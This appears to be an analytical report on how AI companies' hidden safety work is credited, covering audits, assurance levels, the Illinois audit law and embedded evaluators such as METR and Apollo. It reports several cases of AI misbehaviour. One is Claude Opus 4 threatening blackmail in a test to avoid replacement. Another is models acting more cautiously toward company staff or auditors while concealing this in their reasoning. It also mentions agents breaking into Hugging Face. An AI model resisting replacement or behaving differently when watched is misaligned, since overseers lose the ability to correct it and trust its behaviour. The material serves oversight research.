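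Monitoring does have an indicator, which covers how a company detects and prevents misbehaviour by models it uses internally. The criteria are concrete plans tied to what the models can do, published methods for testing the controls, and procedures for investigating a model that may be scheming. General statements don't suffice, and research doesn't count unless the company says how it will use the results. The institute found that OpenAI had a public plan. For models that can automate research in key areas, Anthropic had promised to log all critical AI development activity and have AI analyse the logs.

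The Chinese company Z.ai told the institute that it logs all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses it for abnormal activity and watches for suspicious outputs in real time. Its entry still opens with the lack of a public plan. Z.ai and five others received an F for existential safety as a whole. Outsiders cannot tell how much Z.ai's monitoring counted, because the experts give one grade per area and choose their own weights. The experts also could not check whether Z.ai's description was true.

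The area has four indicators. If the experts weighted them equally, a company that went from an F to an A on monitoring would gain one grade point in that area and about 0.17 in its overall score, which averages all six areas. By comparison, Anthropic's overall score is 0.38 higher than OpenAI's. Another indicator tracks published safety research, counting 46 papers and similar outputs for Anthropic, 40 for Google DeepMind, 28 for OpenAI and none for Z.ai, and another covers support for outside researchers. With equal weights, these two indicators of work that the research community can see would together count for twice as much as monitoring, and a company could improve its grade by moving staff from monitoring to papers.

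Even the top-ranked company gets limited credit. Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, but Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with the commitments that Anthropic and other companies had weakened. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in real use. A corporate customer who reads that has little reason to pay the top-ranked company more.

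### When candour costs

Publishing can also harm a company. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 learnt from fictional emails that a newer system would replace it, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. The testers had deliberately left it few other ways to avoid replacement, and the engineer was fictional. News organisations including the BBC ran headlines about an AI that resorts to blackmail, and many people who saw only the headline could easily have mistaken the test for a real incident.

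The following month Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models, including several made by rivals. Models from every developer it tested sometimes behaved in harmful ways. But the story was already associated with Claude, because Anthropic had looked for the behaviour and reported it. A rival that ran no such test had no results to publish or explain.

The damage was probably limited. Anthropic's revenue has grown quickly since then, so customers were evidently not scared away for long. The tests may also have strengthened its reputation for care among people who read more than the headline. Specialists gave it credit. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's tests for scheming among the company's strengths, and praises the Chinese company Alibaba Cloud for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

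However, Anthropic promotes itself partly on its candour, and a company without that reputation might expect only the bad headlines. Internal red-teaming and incident response are also more likely to attract them than a paper on training methods, because an honest report of either lists what went wrong. The European Commission plans to investigate escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed themselves, and managers at other companies may conclude that it is safer to know less about such failures.

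### The five kinds of work compared

The order below is a judgement of how much public credit the work earns, including credit from customers, and not of its worth. The middle three are close.

| Kind of work | Where credit comes from now | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Production monitoring | Reports of disrupted misuse, accounts of internal monitoring, an indicator in the Safety Index | Companies choose which cases to tell |
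| 2. Internal red-teaming | Findings in system cards, praise from specialists | Successful attacks make bad headlines |
| 3. Incident response | Published incident accounts, indicators in both ratings | Credit arrives together with blame |
| 4. Weight security | SOC 2 reports, one point in the Transparency Index | Little or no reward for stopping states |
| 5. Evaluation maintenance | Almost nothing of its own | Outsiders see the score, not the repairs |

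Funding does not seem to follow this order, since weight security comes fourth but companies pay its specialists well. For monitoring, public credit and executives' own understanding probably reinforce each other, because when the team breaks up a fraud ring, it impresses both the board and journalists.

Evaluation maintenance ranks last for credit and is also hard for executives to understand, so it is the most likely of the five to be neglected relative to publishable work of equal value. The Transparency Index does give companies a point for something similar, measuring and disclosing how much a model's training data overlaps with the tests used to judge it. This is a basic check on whether the model's test scores are meaningful. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap adequately, not even IBM, which earned nearly every other point.

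## How could an audit give credit for work the public cannot see?

An outsider who reads a model's test score can't tell whether anyone has checked the test. An auditor could find out by rerunning the test inside the company and asking staff what they had fixed in it. If she published only her conclusion, the questions would stay secret and the staff who maintain the test would still get some credit. Auditors could check other hidden safety work in the same way, and the public could rely on their conclusions if it trusted the auditors.

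Investors already rely on company accounts in this way without seeing a single invoice, and SOC 2 reports do something similar for selected security controls. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want to apply the idea to everything a leading AI company does for safety and security. Their auditors would check whether the company's claims are true, and also whether its practices meet the relevant standards. (Several of the co-authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably get more work if companies adopted the plan.)

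### One company, four kinds of risk

The proposed audits cover four categories of risk:

- **Intentional misuse**, such as criminals using a model for fraud or cyberattacks.
- **Unintended system behaviour**, from deleting important files to escaping human control.
- **Information security**, including the theft of model weights and customer data.
- **Emergent social phenomena**, meaning harms that arise from how people and AI interact, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

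Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 latest cases in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm. It deliberately leaves out slow changes to society, such as people losing skills because they let AI do their thinking.

All five kinds of hidden safety work fit in these categories, but an auditor could still miss most of it by examining only the company's best-known model. That model may be well guarded while staff use another with wider permissions and fewer safeguards. Someone may also loosen a filter the day after the auditor tests it, or the company may protect its customers' accounts well but leave the machines that store the weights exposed.

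For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to judge the company as a whole, including its models and software, its computing hardware and how that is used, and how people make decisions, such as whether staff cut corners under pressure. They warn that auditors can easily end up checking what is simplest to inspect instead of what is most dangerous. Such an audit would mostly reward work that already earns public credit.

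### How sure the auditor can be

Some audits are much more thorough than others, so the plan includes four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4. The levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, with high confidence, that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What auditors inspect | What they take on trust | What they can largely rule out |
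|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system, with its filters on and off; selected documents; a few key staff | Nearly everything the company tells them | Glaring gaps, and dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, full safety cases, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | That their samples are typical and nobody is deceiving them | Sloppiness, cherry-picked results and ignored policies, in the areas they sample |
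| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, decision or employee, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment, including large secret training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, the chips themselves, surprise inspections by independent teams | That nobody has a completely new way to cheat | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs |

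AAL-4 draws on ideas from arms control. It is meant to satisfy someone who expects the company to cheat, as the United States and China might expect of each other under an AI agreement. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and AAL-2 would be by the middle of the year. They thought heavy investment might make AAL-3 achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all companies near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

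The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 probably matters most for hidden work. A company with excellent documents and careless staff could pass at AAL-1, but at AAL-2 auditors check whether people do what the documents describe. They also repeat a sample of the company's own tests, which could expose a broken one, so evaluation maintenance would finally be seen by people who can judge it.

The costs in the table are loose estimates, but they are small for the largest companies. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Staff time and delay may be a bigger burden. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that employees have to supervise outside evaluators, and that longer evaluations can interfere with release dates.

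### Could competition reward the careful company?

Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would ease the lemons problem by showing customers which companies are careful, so competition could reward "genuinely higher standards rather than marketing alone". In the earlier example, a bank that trusted only half of its possible suppliers offered too little to cover the $600,000 cost of guarding its conversations. If an audit raised its confidence in one supplier to 90%, the bank would pay up to $900,000, and an honest supplier could make a $300,000 profit. The profit from four such customers would cover a $1 million audit, since all four could rely on the same report.

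This works less well for weight security, because customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Brundage and colleagues accept that markets may be too weak on their own, since some developers barely sell to businesses and others may gain by cutting corners. If only the careful companies pay for audits, they bear the cost while the public is still exposed to risks from the rest. Brundage and colleagues therefore also ask governments to require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

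An audit could help hidden work even if no customer read the result. Auditors would normally give the company time to fix problems before publication. A security manager who has spent two years asking for a second layer of protection could then tell her superiors the date by which the board will read that it is missing, unless the company adds it first. This may help her get funding more than praise from outsiders would.

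### Checking a claim about model weights

Suppose a company claims that its weights are protected to SL3, the third of RAND's five security levels. The security level describes the attacker that the protections are meant to stop, and the audit's assurance level (AAL) describes how thoroughly someone has checked the claim. A claim of SL4 with an AAL-1 audit may deserve less trust than a claim of SL3 with a more thorough AAL-2 audit.

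An AAL-1 auditor would spend perhaps six weeks on the claim. Access to the model, which takes up much of an ordinary AAL-1 audit, would hardly help her, because she could learn almost nothing from a model's answers about who can copy it. She would read the security policy, the company's comparison of its defences with RAND's SL3 measures, and the list of places where it stores the weights. She would also interview the head of security and get a signed statement that the list was complete. She could find that the policy describes one layer of defence where SL3 calls for two, but she would not find out if engineers were sharing passwords.

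At AAL-2, a team would spend several months gathering its own evidence. Its members would:

- compare the list of storage places with network records
- choose accounts at random and ask why each one needs access to the weights
- read the records of past incidents and check that the promised repairs happened
- ask engineers, without their managers present, how they get urgent access at night
- have specialists try to steal a dummy file stored in the same way as the weights.

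Random checks are much better at finding general carelessness than a single gap. Suppose 1,000 accounts can reach the weights and 20 of them shouldn't. A random check of 150 accounts has a 96% chance of catching at least one of the 20. If only one account shouldn't have access, the same check has a 15% chance of catching it, and a thief may need only that one. An AAL-2 audit can therefore support a claim that the company runs its security properly, but not that nobody has ever copied the weights.

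The board would read the full report, including which data centre's second layer had failed, how the testers reached the dummy file and what the auditors recommended fixing first. Regulators might see it too, and other employees could read a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of about a page, with the claim, the dates, the parts of the company that the auditors left out, the assurance level, the conclusion and any reservations. The auditor would also attest that the summary was fair. The summary would show customers that someone had checked while revealing little to a thief.

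Redactions are the weak point of such an audit. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, who expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". The auditor's attestation would help only if the auditor could refuse to sign a misleading summary without losing the client.

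The finding would also need an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues suggest deep checks of slow-changing matters, such as general security, once or twice a year, so the AAL-2 finding might last twelve months at most. It should lapse sooner if the company moved the weights to a new data centre, suffered a break-in or greatly widened access. The AAL-1 finding describes documents at one moment, so six months would be generous. Spot checks between audits would make it harder for a company to improve only for the inspection, as the nursing homes did.

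If a company's public SL3 finding expires early, attackers may guess that something is wrong. The auditor could tell the board and regulators immediately and the public after the repair, but customers would rely on an outdated finding until then.

An AAL-2 audit could settle disputes that outsiders can't. The auditor would have the internal access that RAND lacked when it assessed Anthropic, so she could show whether RAND's estimate was too low.

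### Box-ticking and borrowed standards

Critics of audits worry that companies will learn to satisfy the checklist and neglect whatever it leaves out, which would recreate the multitask problem. SOC 2 lends this worry some support. Brundage and colleagues reply that auditors should choose their own methods, widen an inquiry when they find something odd, and attack systems as well as read about them. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal. The new body could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

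That reply is reasonable but incomplete. They acknowledge that financial auditing has continued to struggle with conflicts of interest and excessive attention to procedure since those reforms. Giving auditors more documents doesn't solve the problem either. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited about 30 AI companies, says an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to people, which is a good argument for AAL-2 over AAL-1.

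There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit, and existing laws mostly require companies to have a safety policy without specifying how good it must be. Until that changes, auditors can check companies against their own promises. This favors companies that promise little, because vague commitments are easy to keep. Weight security is easier to judge than most hidden work, because RAND's scale at least specifies the attackers to defend against. Production monitoring has no equivalent scale, so an auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models as promised but would have no agreed way to judge whether that is enough.

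Some models may also behave better for auditors. According to Krywko, the nonprofit lab Transluce reported in August that frontier models respond differently depending on who they think is asking, and tended to answer AI company staff more cautiously. The effects were small on average, but newer models no longer reveal in their written reasoning that they have recognised the person. Such behaviour wouldn't affect an audit of weight security, but it could make a company's monitoring and red-teaming look more successful than they are.

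### Who pays, and who is qualified?

An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and the German payments company Wirecard as examples of what can go wrong when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. They would forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, require a waiting period before people move between auditor and client, and limit the share of an auditor's income that comes from one company. Other professions set that limit at 10% or 15%, but a specialist auditor could hardly stay below it because there are so few frontier AI companies.

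None of this stops a company from replacing a strict auditor with a gentle one. This objection seems to me to have the weakest reply, because the company still chooses the auditor the public is supposed to trust. It would be better if somebody else paid, such as an insurer, a regulator or an industry-wide fund. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence about which arrangement works and don't recommend one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026.

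Friendship, like money, can compromise an auditor. Chiodo and Edwards both told Krywko that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may start to think like them. Brundage and colleagues still see a role for such embedded auditors, partly because American regulators already use them in large banks and nuclear power plants.

The shortage of auditors is serious but easier to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time to assess frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo Research between 15 and 20. If an AAL-2 audit took ten people six months, auditing six companies would take 30 person-years, a tenth of what 300 people could do in a year. That looks manageable, although those people already have other work and several years of AAL-3 audits would need far more of them.

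The proposal is to combine large accounting or security firms with small specialist groups, accredit qualified people, and train academics. Audits of weight security could build on ordinary security testing, which is already a mature business. But auditors would have to recruit from a pool of experts whom AI companies already pay up to $500,000 a year, and each hire might leave one fewer expert to do the work being audited.

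### Letting strangers see the secrets

An audit also gives more people access to information worth stealing. Charnock and colleagues describe how evaluators with deep access to a model could learn how to bypass its safeguards, or work out its size from the probabilities it assigns to words. An auditor with several clients might accidentally pass one company's ideas to another.

Most of the safeguards that Brundage and colleagues suggest come from other industries. A company can let auditors study a model without giving them the weights, use temporary accounts that close automatically, record everything the auditors open, and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. It can also divide secrets among auditors so that no auditor sees them all. More technical methods let each side keep its material hidden from the other during a test. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute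 have tried one, but Brundage and colleagues report that it has worked only on small systems that no customer uses.

The set-up mistakes that outside testers made in 2026 suggest that accidents may be a bigger danger than spying. Auditors who run models therefore need the same containment as the companies. An audit of weight security carries less of this risk, because nobody has to run or copy the model. The most dangerous thing it produces is the full report, which lists ways to get at the weights, and the company can keep that on its own premises.

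### From voluntary promises to law

Six companies have promised to hire auditors. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord had no deadlines until December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the new deadlines. By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

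The auditors may therefore start work a month before the standards are due. Stan adds that they have no deadline to finish. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a company that misses that date faces no penalty. The published commitment is only to hire an auditor, so a six-week review of one model would seem to satisfy it as well as a year inside the company. That could change, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Washington is considering making the agreement legally binding.

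The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it agree to independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. These evaluations cover models, so they would reveal less about a company's security or staffing than the audits Brundage and colleagues propose.

A new Illinois law requires yearly independent audits, which the similar laws in California and New York do not (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, the requirement applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sees this as part of a wider move from disclosure to independent verification.

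Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all the material she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may require her to read it on the premises and forbid her to take notes or copies. Her signed report must describe any important departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

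The Act also addresses some of the objections about money. The company and its auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and the audit rules don't stop it from switching auditors the next year.

The audit covers several kinds of hidden safety work. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it protects unreleased model weights, responds to serious incidents and manages the risks of using its models internally. The auditor checks whether the company follows it. But the Illinois General Assembly did not set a minimum security level, so a company that promises SL2 and delivers it could get a better report than one that promises SL4 and narrowly misses. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which have not yet been written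 for frontier AI.

A company that fails to arrange an audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later violation. An AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more, so a company that cared only about money would lose little or nothing by skipping its first audit.

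## What have the first evaluators inside AI companies delivered?

The first audits under the Illinois law are more than a year away, but Anthropic has let outsiders read some of its confidential safety documents since August 2025. The main group is METR, a nonprofit evaluator whose staff started by checking a single risk report. By October 2026, six of them had company hardware and workspace at Anthropic. OpenAI signed agreements with four groups of evaluators a month later.

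So far these evaluators have mostly studied how models behave and how fast they improve, rather than how well companies protect model weights. Their record is therefore better evidence about whether confidential review works than about the state of hidden safety work.

### One report in ten weeks

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses a trial version of the risk reports that Anthropic now publishes. Anthropic had argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, which it defined as a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR spent about ten weeks checking the argument.

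Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report and a draft critique by the company's stress-testing team. METR also saw sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 had not reached a higher danger level. METR then sent the company a checklist of assumptions to confirm, for instance that nobody had trained the model to hide certain abilities. METR published the checklist but not the answers.

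A company could give false answers to such a checklist, so METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, its internal messaging system, and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account broadly matched the company's. That is reassuring, but one interview is hardly a thorough test.

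METR achieved more by asking a follow-up question. Evaluators learn a lot from a model's written reasoning, but they can trust it less if training has pushed the model to make it look harmless. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic found the contrary evidence itself. Readers of the public report could not have questioned that answer because they never saw it.

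METR judged the redactions by four criteria: what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether its stated reasons were sound, whether it had balanced its own interests fairly against the public's, and whether the cuts affected METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had removed technical details, such as how it filters training data. METR found the cuts small and justified. METR also asked for a summary of the missing evidence on how far Opus 4 had advanced beyond an earlier model, and Anthropic added some information. METR (2026) used the same criteria in March to judge Anthropic's redactions to a report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6.

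In its 2025 review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of sabotage was low. An earlier draft listed 6 significant problems and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems.

METR reached this conclusion partly because Opus 4 wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous. The people who run the company's safeguards deserve little credit for a favourable verdict on those grounds. They would deserve more for a favourable review of a model that could do serious harm without safeguards.

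### Verdicts a company would rather not read

METR (2026) was much more critical in May, when it reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the risks of AI that carries out AI research. METR did not think the section adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the sample size and to the wording and coarseness of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. METR kept the same verdict in an updated version of the review.

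Evaluation maintenance is supposed to catch these faults. A survey with too few respondents, like a worn-out test, can produce a reassuring number. The review documented the fault for both executives and the public. It did not show whether Anthropic had too few people checking its measurements or had written the report in a hurry.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covered the same subject in the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

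METR also had the private version of the August report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. The public version described AI's boost to Anthropic's research as significant but short of a doubling. In the private version, the company's central estimate was a factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

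The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, so it wasn't false. But readers couldn't tell how close that estimate was to the threshold or how unsure Anthropic was about it. METR's complaint that the report understated the pace of progress seems fair, although the gap was small. Only someone who had seen both versions could have made that complaint.

### Most of the key evidence stays private

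On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a much larger study of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the speed-up came from AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. That is roughly half a person-year, or about a tenth of the effort in the earlier example of a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit.

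Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. METR's main analysis of test scores gave 1.9 times, but other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Their conclusion therefore also depended on other evidence, much of which readers cannot see.

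Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the missing material mattered to a finding. METR reported that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

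Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR had found the much smaller redactions in 2025 reasonable. This time it recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

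Research speed is a difficult case for confidential review because almost any good evidence about it is also useful to a rival. An evaluator who checked how quickly a company reviews monitoring alarms could probably publish more. One who tested weight security could at least publish a narrow conclusion, such as that her team tried for a month to copy a dummy file and failed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks evaluators cannot yet reach narrow conclusions of this kind about the risk of losing control of AI. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that researchers have no settled methods for measuring that risk and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. To develop standards, many researchers would need to see the evidence and argue about it, which they cannot do if they have to trust an evaluator's private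 judgement. Her objection applies less to the security of model weights, because a competent auditor can check whether 20 people have access they don't need with existing methods.

### Who gets the credit?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, congratulated Anthropic on letting METR investigate. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) He would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report at all. He also supported a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, so that legislators could see what was withheld from the public.

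News coverage was less flattering. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, under a headline that mentioned calls for a slowdown. A reader would probably have come away more worried about Anthropic than about rivals that had not opened their records. Something similar happened when Anthropic published its blackmail tests, but this time an outsider wrote the report and the company couldn't choose its conclusions.

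The credit also goes to the company as a whole. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for its openness but did not praise the staff who maintain its tests or review its alarms. An evaluator can point out good work as well as bad, but METR devotes most of its reviews to disagreements, because those are what a company needs to fix. A security engineer who wants recognition might prefer a sentence confirming that her team does its job well.

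### What does "employee-like access" mean?

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier AI company to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so alone if necessary. These embedded evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar pledge.

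Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had begun to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was embedding outsiders because it couldn't make all the relevant information public, as some of it would help malicious people or competitors. The company also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. It was in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents had broken into.

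*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six people from METR can use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team can. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. That is a real safeguard, but the November assessment suggests it has limits, because METR controlled its own conclusions there too, yet Anthropic decided how much of the supporting evidence anyone could read.

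Starting with GPT-4, OpenAI gave independent groups early versions of its models before release, and they used their own methods to test things such as how well a model could hack. These testers see what a model does but little of how the company trained it. The agreements that OpenAI signed on November 16 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce can also cover source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible, depending on the assessment.

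*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms of Apollo's work at OpenAI. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would notice, and it will publish two reports. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
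| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Access | Nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Selected models, training data, test results, records and monitoring systems |
| Company's power over publication | No veto over the risk analysis | May request cuts to confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests may have missed. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also notes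 a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, so it evidently values its independence.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it did receive free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. METR lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as other companies that have given it access and tokens, which it also uses for its research and engineering. In August it announced about $71 million in funding commitments, so losing free tokens would probably not ruin it, but losing access would hurt it much more.

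That dependence is one of the main objections in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026), which concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to decline the job.

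The objection about authority is right, and only a law could fully answer it. But METR published its harsh review in May, and by August Anthropic was giving it much deeper access, which is evidence against the stronger claim that METR can't risk criticising Anthropic. A harder test would come if METR published something that threatened a major product launch.

### What staff tell the evaluators

Critics of OpenAI's programme object mainly to the restrictions on talking to employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance, which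 an ordinary employee would not have to do.

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that an important test was broken for two weeks and nobody noticed. Apollo could look for the gap in the test records and report what it found. If the records were inconclusive, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could disclose that and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, but it couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

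There is a case for the rule, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story, and an attestation makes the company responsible for the facts. OpenAI also has some reason to cooperate, since repeated refusals would look bad. But the rule is most restrictive where records are poorest, such as when staff feel pressured to skip a check before a launch.

The rule also weakens interviews as a check on the company's honesty. METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees in 2025 to check whether the company's written answers were true. Under Apollo's terms, an employee could contradict a written answer from OpenAI, and the public might learn only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

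OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. The company said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that evaluators were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

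Mowshowitz thinks the programme is welcome but does not meet Altman's pledge, which seems right. Both companies gave evaluators more than the law required, and six people for four months is two person-years, nearly four times what METR put into its November assessment. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to hear a colleague's concern doesn't have an employee's access.

### Three dismissals

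The rules on talking to evaluators matter more because OpenAI has fired staff in a dispute over how they handled information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni described their dismissals in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job.

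Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the letter, he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter warned that the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking openly, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

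OpenAI disputed this account. It said an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that it had not dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It called their conduct a breach of trust but did not say publicly what they had shared.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and what OpenAI had permitted. A company that protects its secrets has to be able to fire people who leak them, including safety staff. Both accounts could also be partly true, if the researchers broke a rule that the company would have overlooked in a less awkward case.

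Whoever is right, employees now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator. An engineer can't easily tell when an answer goes beyond her duty to cooperate and becomes a breach of trust. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff written permission to answer evaluators' questions and promising not to punish honest mistakes. This would take very little effort and would also make the interviews more useful to managers.

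### Evaluators as targets

An evaluator that works with several companies also has secrets to protect. In February, METR (2026) said it restricts which programs can run on its computers, allows only approved devices to access most services, and lets researchers see transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

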